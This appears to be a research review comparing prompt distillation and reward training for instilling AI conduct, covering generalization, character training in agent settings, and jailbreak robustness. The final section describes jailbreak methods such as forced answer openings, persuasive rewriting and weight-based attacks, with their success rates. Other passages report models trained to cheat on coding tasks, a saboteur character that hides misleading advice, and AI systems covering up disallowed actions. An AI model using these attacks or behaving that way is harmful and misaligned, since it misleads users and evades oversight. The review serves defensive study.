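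In every row of the table, both students beat their teacher, the prompted model. Ye and colleagues suggest, in discussing their other experiments, that the student benefits from extra training questions. But the training uses no reference answers, so on medical questions any benefit has to come through the teacher's probabilities. Training may remove some of the teacher's inconsistency. If a teacher chooses the right option with probability 0.6 on every question, it scores 60% on average, while a student that always chooses the teacher's most probable option scores 100%. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would apply to both on-policy and off-policy distillation, which fits the table.

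The out-of-distribution check was IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions that a program can verify. It was run only on models trained for mathematics and text games, whose prompts contained lessons drawn from earlier attempts. In the experiment with the game Frozen Lake, the untrained model scored 67.3 on IF-Eval, the off-policy student 65.1 and the on-policy student 67.1. In the mathematics experiment, the scores were 81.3, 81.2 and 81.7. When only the most useful lessons were used, the on-policy student scored 0.1 to 1.3 points higher on IF-Eval than the off-policy student.

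Another run distilled the safety prompt from Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B and tested the students on medical questions. The on-policy student kept its original accuracy and finished about four points above the off-policy one. These checks show that on-policy distillation damages other abilities less, but neither IF-Eval nor the medical test measures whether the distilled behaviour spreads to new subjects.

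### The direction of the divergence

Ye and colleagues changed both the source of the training text and the divergence. Their off-policy students minimized forward KL and their on-policy students minimized reverse KL, so either change could explain the gains.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the two separately, along with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle much like the card game. The teachers had been fine-tuned on each task and had no special prompt. The main comparison did not include a model trained with reward.

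The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% whatever the text and learning rate. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better with the student's text. Forgetting depended on the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one, with only modest differences between the two kinds of text. The forgetting result conflicts with *Retaining by Doing* and *RL's Razor*, and suggests that unmatched learning rates may explain some of the forgetting that others attribute to off-policy text.

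The update formulas help explain why reverse KL is more fragile. Forward KL changes each token's score in proportion to the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL multiplies its correction by the student's own probability. If a student refuses with probability 0.001 and its teacher with probability 0.9, forward KL pushes towards refusal with a strength of 0.899 and reverse KL with only 0.009. Text written by a teacher is likely to contain more places where the student gives the right continuation a probability near zero.

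Training on their own text did help students do better on harder versions of Countdown than the training had covered, with either divergence. This is closer to the generalization at issue than accuracy on familiar questions is, but the advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reward training.

### One constitution and five training methods

Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, compared prompt distillation with reward training directly. They shortened and adapted Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then used it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct in five ways, without ever showing it to the student models. The training questions came from a safety dataset and concerned violence, incitement, aiding crimes and violations of privacy.

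1. In on-policy distillation, the student answered each question four times, and a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt marked every token.
2. In off-policy distillation, the same teacher wrote the answers, and the student trained on them with the same objective.
3. In reward training with GRPO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged four answers to each question, giving 70% of the mark for correctness and 30% for tone.
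4. In one form of iterative SFT, Sonnet criticized the student's answers over several rounds, and the student trained on the improved versions.
5. In the other form, Qwen3-4B criticized and improved its own answers.

The test came from BullshitBench, a set of questions that sound reasonable but make no sense. In one, developers accept 64% of an AI's code suggestions, a rate rising by eight points a quarter, and the user asks how to organize code review once it reaches 100%. A model that has learned the constitution's honesty principles should object to the premise, even though the safety questions include no questions like this one. Kirkby and O'Neill used 50 of these questions and rewrote another 50 to make sense, so that a model couldn't do well overall by rejecting everything.

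Only on-policy distillation improved on the untrained model. It rejected more of the nonsense, scored as high as Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, and did not start refusing sensible questions. GRPO and off-policy distillation performed about the same as the untrained model, as did the version of iterative SFT in which the student criticized itself.

If this result holds more widely, on-policy text matters but does not explain reward training's advantage, because the on-policy GRPO run gained nothing. Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that a model needs both its own text and feedback on every token, but the experiment is too small to establish this. With 50 questions and pushback rates near one half, the difference between two models has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in any of the other arms.

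The reward arm also had a narrower training signal than distillation. The teacher's token probabilities could reflect anything in the constitution, including its passages on honesty, while the judge scored each answer only on correctness and tone. If the model already answered most of the safety questions well, the four answers in a group would have received similar scores, and GRPO would have had little to learn from. Scoring honesty separately or using larger groups might have changed the outcome. Too few training steps is a less likely explanation, since GRPO trained for 300 steps and distillation for only 150.

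The off-policy arm may have failed because of its training objective, not because of how off-policy training generalizes. Kirkby and O'Neill used the same objective on the teacher's text as on the student's. Piskorz and colleagues' results suggest that such objectives can work badly on teacher-written text, where forward KL would have worked well. Kirkby and O'Neill also tested only one small model, and they call the result an early signal. They published it on the website of Baseten, a company that sells services for running and training models.

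### The same rubric as a prompt and as a reward

A larger comparison supports their findings about reward training. Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote marking criteria. For a question about mild ear pain, the criteria include explaining the possible causes and not recommending ear drops without asking what they are.

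Bablani and colleagues at Apple used these criteria in two ways. In distillation, the teacher had the criteria in its prompt and scored every token of the student's answer. In GRPO, GPT-4.1 checked the answer against each criterion and combined the results into one score. Both methods used the same 2,000 conversations for training and 2,500 others for testing.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.169 before training, 0.193 after GRPO and between 0.203 and 0.215 after four versions of on-policy distillation. The GPT-4.1 judge that supplied GRPO's reward also scored the test, which should have favoured GRPO. GRPO also generated eight answers per question, while distillation generated one. Off-policy SFT with the rubrics left the score unchanged at 0.169.

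Llama-3.1-8B showed a wider gap, scoring up to 0.213 after distillation and 0.116 after GRPO. But the untrained Llama scored 0.141, so GRPO lowered the score it was supposed to raise. We can therefore learn little from that run about what reward training can do when it works. The Qwen comparison is fairer, and distillation's advantage there was only 0.01 to 0.02, with a standard error of up to 0.008 on each score and a single training run per method.

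The teacher also received different criteria for every question, whereas a developer's instruction stays fixed. The student therefore had to learn what good criteria have in common, such as asking for missing information. It learned this well enough to improve on new health questions. Bablani and colleagues found a similar ranking when they trained on science rubrics and tested on a different set of research questions, with distillation scoring 66.6% and GRPO 57.6%.

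### Harm to reasoning

Reward training did better in other direct comparisons, even though both methods trained on the student's own text. In these studies, the teacher's prompt contained a solution to the problem rather than instructions about how to behave.

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time and tested it on all five. In the self-distillation arm, the teacher was a copy of the model whose prompt contained one of the student's own correct answers. The table gives accuracy on the training subject and the average change on the other four.

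| Training subject | Untrained accuracy (%) | Self-distillation, same subject (%) | Self-distillation, other subjects (points) | GRPO, same subject (%) | GRPO, other subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | −12.8 | 51.0 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | −16.6 | 68.9 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | −7.1 | 76.2 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | −12.5 | 72.4 | +0.9 |
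| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | +0.9 | 66.3 | −2.1 |

The two methods did about equally well on the training subject, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. Self-distillation caused large losses outside that subject after training on each of the four science subjects, while GRPO caused none. Each figure is an average over four training runs, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same thing happened with programming. An earlier evaluation of this method had tested models on their training problems, using additional test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept half the problems out of training. On those problems, GRPO raised the scores of three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while self-distillation lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

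These results rule out the simplest version of the idea that reward generalizes because the model trains on its own text. Adhinarta and colleagues also proved that distillation from p*, the ideal teacher implied by a reward, would begin by moving the model in the same direction as reward training. They compared each method's first update with the one that would most increase reward on new programming problems. On Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for self-distillation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The distillation updates were far less noisy, but they pointed slightly away from higher reward.

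Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, offer an explanation. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote about 13,000 tokens per mathematics problem, including 182 words that express doubt or prompt a check, such as "wait" and "maybe". When its prompt included a full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, including nine such words. A student model, which works without the solution, still needs the doubt and checking that a teacher model with the solution can omit.

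Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a model on two SFT datasets of 800 correct answers. The model had written both before training, one with solutions in its prompt and one without. SFT on the answers written without solutions lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 54.8% to 51.0%, while SFT on the answers written with solutions lowered it to 20.2%. Both datasets were off-policy in the strict sense, so the larger drop came from the prompt's effect on the answers.

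On-policy training did not prevent the damage. When a teacher with full solutions marked the student's own attempts, the AIME score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. When Kim and colleagues added a penalty on words of doubt to GRPO, answers also became shorter and scores fell, though by less. This is good evidence that losing these words, or the checking that goes with them, contributes to the damage.

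Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, isolated the effect of the teacher's prompt but did not include a comparison with training on reward. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, always trained on its own text. Before training, it averaged 37.2% on three mathematics competitions. Learning from the larger Qwen3-8B raised this to 39.2%. When the same teacher had the solution in its prompt, the student scored 35.0% after training, and when the teacher was a copy of the student with the solution, it scored 30.8%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution.

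Kaur and colleagues trained five reasoning models with full solutions, and all five lost accuracy, one of them by less than one point. Models that answer without long reasoning gained slightly on a different task. The reasoning models lost accuracy mainly when they had room to write long answers, where reconsidering is most useful.

A prompt about conduct does not necessarily have this effect. The honesty instruction in *Behavioral Traits*, for example, told the teacher to check uncertain steps, which should make words of doubt more likely. Bablani and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt directly, using the same on-policy method for both. Students scored 0.034 to 0.079 higher when the teacher's prompt contained marking criteria than when it contained a reference answer.

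Criteria in the teacher's prompt moved its probabilities away from the student's by about the same amount on the student's text as on the reference answer, 0.326 and 0.313 per token. A reference answer in the prompt moved them by 1.666 per token on its own text but only 0.189 on the student's. Criteria can apply to whatever the student writes, while a reference answer is most informative when the text already follows it.

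Adhinarta and colleagues found something similar in another self-distillation method, where the teacher reasons at length and the student answers directly. Replacing the solution in the teacher's prompt with one for a different problem barely changed the average result. Letting the teacher reason at length made a large difference, and the students began to write out their reasoning too. They picked up the teacher's manner of answering, which is closer to what a developer hopes to distil from a prompt about conduct.

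### Behaviour the student never shows

Training on a student's own text can also fail when the student rarely produces the desired behaviour. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to call itself "EdgeRunner AI", using a teacher with a paragraph about this identity in its prompt. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the model never used the name. It had never produced the name during training either, so the teacher had no examples of it to reinforce.

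Lazaridis and colleagues then put the paragraph in the student's prompt for half of its training attempts, and removed it when calculating the update. When asked directly about its identity, the model now gave the new name 56% to 67% of the time. Purely on-policy text had failed, but half of this text was technically off-policy, since the student wouldn't have written it without the prompt.

Reward training has the same limit, but off-policy distillation does not, because the teacher's answers contain the name from the start. Kirkby and O'Neill's result may not extend to every behaviour, because Qwen3-4B already objected to some nonsense questions before training, and on-policy distillation could strengthen that existing behaviour.

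The mathematics experiment in *EDGE-OPD* adds to the evidence of harm. Self-distillation with worked solutions lowered the score on a 2025 competition from 53.1% to 46.7%. Another version scored 57.5%. It rewarded answers based on the result of a checking program, and used the teacher only to divide the credit for each answer among that answer's tokens. These differences are uncertain because the experiment used one model and only 30 competition problems, but they are consistent with the larger studies.

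### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by training one model on one set of questions towards one written standard of conduct. The standard would be a fixed instruction, such as a constitution, and the same text would serve as the teacher's prompt and the judge's marking criteria. The comparison would need at least four arms:

| Arm | Who writes the text | Feedback |
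|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | Prompted teacher | Every token, forward KL |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token, forward KL |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token, reverse KL |
| Reward training | Student | One score per answer |

The two forward-KL arms differ only in the training text, and the two on-policy distillation arms differ only in the divergence. Comparing reward training with distillation is harder, because a judge and a prompted teacher may apply the same constitution differently. A fifth arm could remove this difference by summing the prompted teacher's token scores over each answer and giving GRPO the total as a single score. It would have the same target as on-policy reverse-KL distillation and differ only in giving feedback once per answer instead of once per token. None of the comparisons above included such an arm.

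The researchers would need to tune the learning rate separately for each arm, since Piskorz and colleagues found that it can matter more than the source of the text. They would also have to choose checkpoints using questions outside the test set. In their mathematics and game experiments, Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the scores. Ideally, the models would show the behaviour equally often on the training subject before the researchers compared them on other subjects. Otherwise, a model that had simply learned the behaviour more strongly would appear to generalize better.

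The test should measure the behaviour itself on unrelated subjects, with several training runs per arm. About 800 questions would be enough for a five-point difference between two models to reach two standard errors. If on-policy distillation and reward training did equally well and off-policy distillation did worse, the likely cause would be whether the model trained on its own text. If reward training beat all three distillation arms, including on questions where the teacher behaved well, the advantage would have to come from the reward score.

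## Transfer from training conversations to unfamiliar settings

Much alignment training takes place in conversations, but people also use the same models as agents that search files, run programs and send emails with little supervision. An agent works inside a scaffold, the software that lists the model's tools, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. A model that has learned to admit uncertainty in chat might still, as an agent, email a customer a confident claim it never checked.

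*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour may fail to carry over either because the model meets an unfamiliar situation or because it runs in an unfamiliar scaffold. Behaviour seems to carry over more easily to a new subject than to a new scaffold. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of a character answering questions in one subject, then asked about others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Models trained on the sycophantic character were still too agreeable, and those trained on the "hallucinatory" one still made things up with confidence. Models trained on an evil character showed the trait less strongly. Copying examples can carry a trait to new subjects, but these models were still answering questions with advice.

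### How open character training works

The clearest test of a new scaffold began with models trained for another purpose. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open method for giving an AI assistant a chosen character. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on eleven characters, among them a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one and a saboteur that hides bad advice in helpful-looking answers. For each model and character, the method runs as follows:

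1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. Some questions come from a general dataset, and others are meant to bring out particular statements in the constitution.
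3. The student answers the same questions without the constitution.
4. Training teaches the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own, using direct preference optimization (DPO).
5. The student then writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. The nonchalant Llama decided that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".
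6. The student also holds 2,000 conversations with itself, each ten turns long, playing the same character on both sides.
7. The student trains on these 12,000 transcripts by SFT.

Steps 2 to 4 are prompt distillation with pairs of answers in place of single examples. DPO computes a margin for each pair:

m = β · [ ln( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − ln( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ]

Here p is the student's current probability for a whole answer and p₀ is its probability before training. The loss is ln(1 + e^−m). It starts at 0.69, when the margin m is zero, and falls as training makes the teacher's answer more likely relative to the student's old answer. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training makes the teacher's answer 20 times more likely and the student's old answer 20 times less likely, the margin is 0.1 × ln 400 ≈ 0.60 and the loss is 0.44. They also added a drift penalty and a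 small amount of ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers.

DPO never scores a new attempt. The teacher's answers are off-policy throughout, and the student's own answers become outdated as it changes.

Training affected the models' traits somewhat beyond what the constitutions described. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. GLM 4.5 Air judged from the reply which trait the model had picked. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training also made models avoid traits opposed to the desired ones, although the constitutions focused on what the character should be. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate models may be circular.

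The saboteur, whose constitution told it to give plausible information that might mislead people, also did worse on multiple-choice tests. The Llama version's score fell from 59.2% to 41.9% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only from 60.8% to 56.7% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. These tests are scored from the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so it doesn't write a reply in which it could play a role. Maiya and colleagues think the habit of misleading people may have carried over to this very different format, but training on many subtly wrong answers could also have damaged the model's knowledge.

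### The same characters in an agent's emails

In a 2026 follow-up, researchers ran the released models as agents. Each model received a long system prompt listing its tools and describing its working context, followed by a task from a user. It called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researchers then tested whether the model's character was still recognizable from the body of the email.

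The follow-up used the classifier from the original study. Maiya and colleagues had fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model suited to classifying text, to identify which of the eleven characters had written a chat reply. The follow-up covered only ten characters because access to the saboteur was restricted. The classifier's score was the F1 averaged over the characters, which penalizes both missed characters and wrong guesses. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

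The classifier scored 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma on ordinary chat questions, but between 0.29 and 0.55 on the agents' emails. Some of the character still carried over to the emails, since the original models scored close to chance on them and models with only the DPO stage scored between 0.18 and 0.26. The results also varied a good deal between characters.

An email sent by an agent differs from a chat reply in both its format and its setting. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the agent material from the system prompt and asked the models to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the agent setting, and a smaller part came from the email format.

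This check partly answers the objection that the classifier had learned from chat replies and might be bad at reading emails. The classifier would have had the same difficulty with the drafts, yet it recognized their characters better. But emails written at the end of a long task may also be shorter or more formulaic than drafts, and a human reader might notice traces of character that the classifier missed.

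A greater limitation is the type of behaviour tested, since Maiya and colleagues describe their training as changing manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. A model arguably should drop its sarcasm when it writes to a client, but it should stay honest. The follow-up included the loving character and one devoted to human flourishing, but the classifier recognized them by how they wrote and did not assess what the agents did with their tools.

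The follow-up also had no reward-trained model for comparison. Maiya and colleagues suggest replacing the DPO stage with reinforcement learning, which would have provided one. Without that comparison, the character could have been lost because of a weakness in distillation or because the training consisted of conversations.

### Reward training on conversations

Models trained on reward can show the same gap. MacDiarmid and colleagues used standard alignment training, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to try to repair models that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the models then behaved safely on chat-like prompts but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. RLHF scores the model's own attempts, but here that was not enough to make good behaviour transfer to a new scaffold.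 *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* cites this result and similar ones for web-browsing agents, but notes that the usual size of the gap is unknown.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested SFT and reward training on tool use, though the SFT arm was not prompt distillation. The researchers replaced descriptive tool names with meaningless ones, such as "Tool_a2fb" for "calculate_distance_by_coords". The table gives accuracy before and after the change for two of the tools. The first column was calculated from the share of accuracy that each model kept.

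| Model (accuracy in %) | Original names | Distance tool renamed | Map-search tool renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3 | 22.8 | 19.1 |
| SFT, 200 steps | 65.6 | 51.0 | 32.1 |
| SFT, 800 steps | 82.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
| Reward training, 40 steps | 54.0 | 49.9 | 50.5 |

In the two tests with renamed tools, the reward-trained model kept 92% and 93% of its accuracy, while the model with 800 steps of SFT kept 63% and 69%. This gap isn't clear evidence for reward, because the SFT model started out much more accurate and the two were about equally accurate with the new names. The SFT model at 200 steps is a closer match for the reward-trained one. It did about as well with the distance tool renamed and 18 points worse with the map-search tool renamed, so reward training had an advantage in one of the two cases.

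After 800 steps of SFT, the model still called the distance tool by its old name 22% of the time, compared with 8% for both the untrained and the reward-trained model. This resembles the Sokoban failure with renamed moves, which Lin and colleagues fixed by varying the names in the SFT examples.

### From one coding benchmark to another

Distillation did better than reward training in one comparison across programming benchmarks. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to learn from their own mistakes. A model attempts a task and periodically reviews its work, picking out a likely mistake and writing a short lesson about it. A program returns the task to that point, and the model chooses again with the lesson in its context. Training then teaches the model to take the revised action from the original history, without the lesson. To protect existing skills,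 the model also trains on actions from successful attempts.

Removing the lesson improved results on both tasks. On Sokoban, the version trained without the lesson solved 78.4% of puzzles within 128 attempts, while a version trained on the same revised actions with the lesson left in solved 72.0%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 89.2% without the lesson and 84.8% with it.

To measure transfer, Ge and colleagues trained three models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, then tested them on MBPP, another coding benchmark. Each score is the percentage of MBPP problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

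| Training on CodeContests | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| GRPO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 74.1 |
| Counterfactual Distillation | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

GRPO lowered the scores of all three models by 2.1 to 4.2 points, while distillation left one unchanged and raised the other two slightly. Most of these percentages are consistent with a test set of 378 problems, so the largest loss would be about 16 problems and the largest gain about seven. The fact that GRPO lowered all three scores is more convincing than the size of any one difference.

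A score over 128 attempts measures the range of problems a model can solve, and it can fall even if the model becomes more reliable. Suppose only an unusual approach solves a certain problem, and the model uses it in 2% of attempts. The model then has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. If training cuts use of that approach to 0.2%, the chance falls to 23%, although someone who takes only one answer will barely notice the change.

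GRPO is prone to this because it reinforces approaches that already succeed often. On CodeContests itself, it roughly doubled Qwen2.5-72B's success rate on a single attempt, from 10.0% to 20.5%, but raised the rate of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts only from 33.9% to 37.0%. Adding distillation after GRPO lowered the single-attempt rate to 17.1% and raised the 128-attempt rate to 47.9%. The MBPP result therefore shows that GRPO narrowed the range of what the models could do, but it doesn't show that they became worse at basic programming on a typical attempt.

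The interpretation of the MBPP result also depends on whether the distilled models had already been through GRPO. Ge and colleagues' main distilled models had, but they also trained some on CodeContests without it. If the models in the MBPP test had been through GRPO first, distillation reversed a loss that GRPO had caused; otherwise, it avoided the loss.

The lessons in Counterfactual Distillation are also very different from a prompt about conduct, which stays the same for every question. The model writes a new lesson for each mistake, and the lesson can draw on information from the environment, such as a failed test. The student has to learn what many such corrections have in common, which could make it better at solving problems without making it more honest. Moving from one set of programming problems to another is also a smaller change than moving from chat to tool use.

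Distillation did worse than GRPO in Adhinarta and colleagues' programming tests, and it narrowed the range of solutions in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' graph tasks. In both studies, the teacher's prompt included a correct answer. The lessons used by Ge and colleagues instead steered the model away from something it had already tried. The information given to the teacher may explain these conflicting results better than the choice between distillation and reward does.

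### Narrow data or the training method

Poor transfer has been reported in Claude as well as in small open models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Claude's training includes both SFT and reward, so the update does not show whether either method is responsible.

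Narrow training data explains these failures better than the choice of method does. With both methods, good behaviour learned in conversations has transferred to other settings in some experiments and not in others. Distilled characters faded in emails that models wrote as agents, but training on Anthropic's advice dataset, which contained only conversations, reduced Claude's misconduct as an agent to about 1%. Models trained with RLHF on chat prompts remained misaligned as agents, but when OpenAI rewarded a model for good traits, it improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, including one that tested for deception during tool use. If the method were the main cause, one of the two should have failed much more consistently.

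Researchers have also improved transfer by changing only the training data. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, added varied system prompts and unused tools to reward training. In the email test, models that had also trained on biographies and conversations with themselves kept more of their character than models with only the DPO stage, even though the added text contained no agent tasks. This second comparison is weaker evidence because those models had also trained for longer.

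The training method may still affect transfer. In Kirkby and O'Neill's small test with nonsense questions, only on-policy distillation transferred honesty from safety questions. Reward training did modestly better than SFT in the test with renamed tools, but that test measures whether a model reads its instructions, and the SFT examples did not come from a prompted teacher.

Separating the two explanations would require training four versions of one model on the same constitution, two by distillation and two by reward. In each pair, one version would train only on conversations and the other on both conversations and agent tasks. If adding the tasks closed most of the gap under both methods, the cause would be the data. The test should score what the agents do, such as whether they report a failed check, because a classifier of writing style can't detect a lie written in the expected style.

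"Narrow" may mean more than a lack of tools in the data. The advice dataset also had no tools, but its conversations included reasoning about why an action would be right or wrong, while the character datasets mostly taught a way of speaking. Claude Sonnet 4 was also far more capable than the models in the email test, and a model with 4 to 8 billion parameters may be less able to stay in character while working out which tool to call.

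## Resistance to adversarial prompts

People who want harmful help from a model often keep trying after it refuses. They might disguise the request as fiction, make it sound more persuasive, force the first words of the answer, or have another model revise the prompt until it works. If these attacks overcame refusal distilled from a safety prompt more easily than refusal learned from reward, developers would have a good reason to prefer reward.

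A student trained on its teacher's refusals learns how a refusal begins, but may learn little about what to do once an answer has begun some other way. A reward depends on the finished answer, so it can penalize harm wherever it appears. But a reward-trained model practises only on what it writes, so once it opens nearly every answer with a refusal, it gets little further practice at stopping partway through a harmful one. OpenAI's trait-trained model resisted hostile character prompts better than its baseline, but the study had no distilled model for comparison.

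### From a safety prompt to a refusal

A model can often recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used this ability to produce training data for refusals. A frozen copy of the student received each harmful request with the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered out unsafe answers. The student then trained by SFT on the harmful requests without the instruction, paired with the remaining answers and their reasoning, and on harmless requests with ordinary answers.

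Filtering alone did not work. In one test, Lee and colleagues left out the instruction and kept only requests that the model answered safely in all five attempts. A request that the model answers safely half the time has a 1/32 chance of passing this filter, so it mostly kept requests that needed no training. On a combined measure of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, where lower is better, Qwen3-8B scored 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training without the instruction and 4.5% after training with it.

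Lee and colleagues also prove that, of all the ways to answer a request that always pass the filter, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the model's own distribution of answers with the rejected ones removed. If the model answers safely with probability 0.2, the divergence is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and any other mix of safe answers has a larger one. Reward training with a small drift penalty approaches the same target if a grader gives 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Distillation has a somewhat different target because the refusal instruction changes the mix of safe answers. If that change is small, distillation and reward train the model toward much the same behaviour on the training requests.

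Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that SFT spreads the training signal too evenly over an answer. Their method, OPSA, instead distills on-policy from a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the model given a safety prompt. For harmless requests, the teacher gets a different prompt that encourages helpfulness.

The teacher's corrections to Qwen3-0.6B were concentrated at the start of an answer. On the model's own answers to 500 harmful requests, the divergence between the two peaked in the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was highest on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and on markers that begin a document, such as "Title". After OPSA training, the student matched the teacher on these tokens more closely than a ThinkSafe student did. OPSA trains for this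 match, though, so only attacks can show whether it makes refusal harder to break.

Distilling a safety prompt can teach a model only the behaviour that the prompt produces in the teacher. Fu and colleagues measure the prompt's effect with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the teacher answers unsafely without the prompt and safely with it. If the teacher answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and a prompt makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. Before training, they compared the flip rates of 30 candidate prompts and chose the prompt with the highest.

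To check the measure, they trained three models with three prompts each, using prompts with flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, prompts with higher flip rates produced less harmful students, a rank correlation of −1. Three prompts in random order would produce this correlation one time in six, but the same result in all three models makes chance an unlikely explanation. So few prompts can't show whether the flip rate would distinguish between two good prompts.

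### Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same requests using either ThinkSafe's SFT or OPSA. On three fixed sets of harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 54.1% of the time before training, 17.2% after ThinkSafe and 12.5% after OPSA. OPSA models also refused fewer harmless requests (7.0% compared with 9.9%) and scored three points higher on reasoning tests. Some of this difference may come from the teacher's extra prompt for harmless requests, which ThinkSafe does not use.

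They then used four kinds of attack on 159 harmful requests. The table shows how often an attempt succeeded, averaged over the five models.

| Kind of attack (success in %) | Before safety training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises written by people | 47.2 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| A forced opening to the answer | 36.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 16.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Repeated revision by an attacker model | 42.8 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

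OPSA had a clear advantage only against forced openings, where it did better in all five models. This fits the finding about early tokens, because forced openings interfere with the tokens OPSA corrects most. Against an attacker model that kept revising its prompts, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models.

Average success rates can also make a model look safer than it is, since an attacker needs only one success. Human-written disguises worked in 0.7% of attempts against the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B, but at least one of them worked for 61.6% of the requests. That share was 90.6% for the ThinkSafe version, and at least 96% for both versions of the other four models.

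Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found a more serious weakness when they attacked Qwen3-4B with 100 harmful requests. One attack used the model's weights to search for text that would make it start complying before it had reasoned about the request. The model resisted this attack 79% of the time before safety training, 88% after ThinkSafe and only 63% after OPSA. OPSA did much better against two attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt, resisting 98% and 96%. Concentrating refusal in the opening tokens may help against a crude forced opening but make the model easy to attack for someone who can optimize against those tokens. The study tested only one model on these requests, and the 16-point drop after OPSA could be partly due to chance.

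None of these attacks was used on a reward-trained model, so they can't show whether reward would have held up better.

### Distillation and reward side by side

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-0.6B. The reward for GRPO combined a safety classifier's score with a score for correct formatting. On their combined measure of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, the model scored 48.2% before training, 37.0% after GRPO, 29.7% after ThinkSafe and 28.9% after on-policy distillation with the same refusal instruction. ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including data generation, compared with 21 for GRPO and 37 for on-policy distillation. GRPO and on-policy distillation both scored 45.7% on reasoning, slightly above ThinkSafe's 44.0%.

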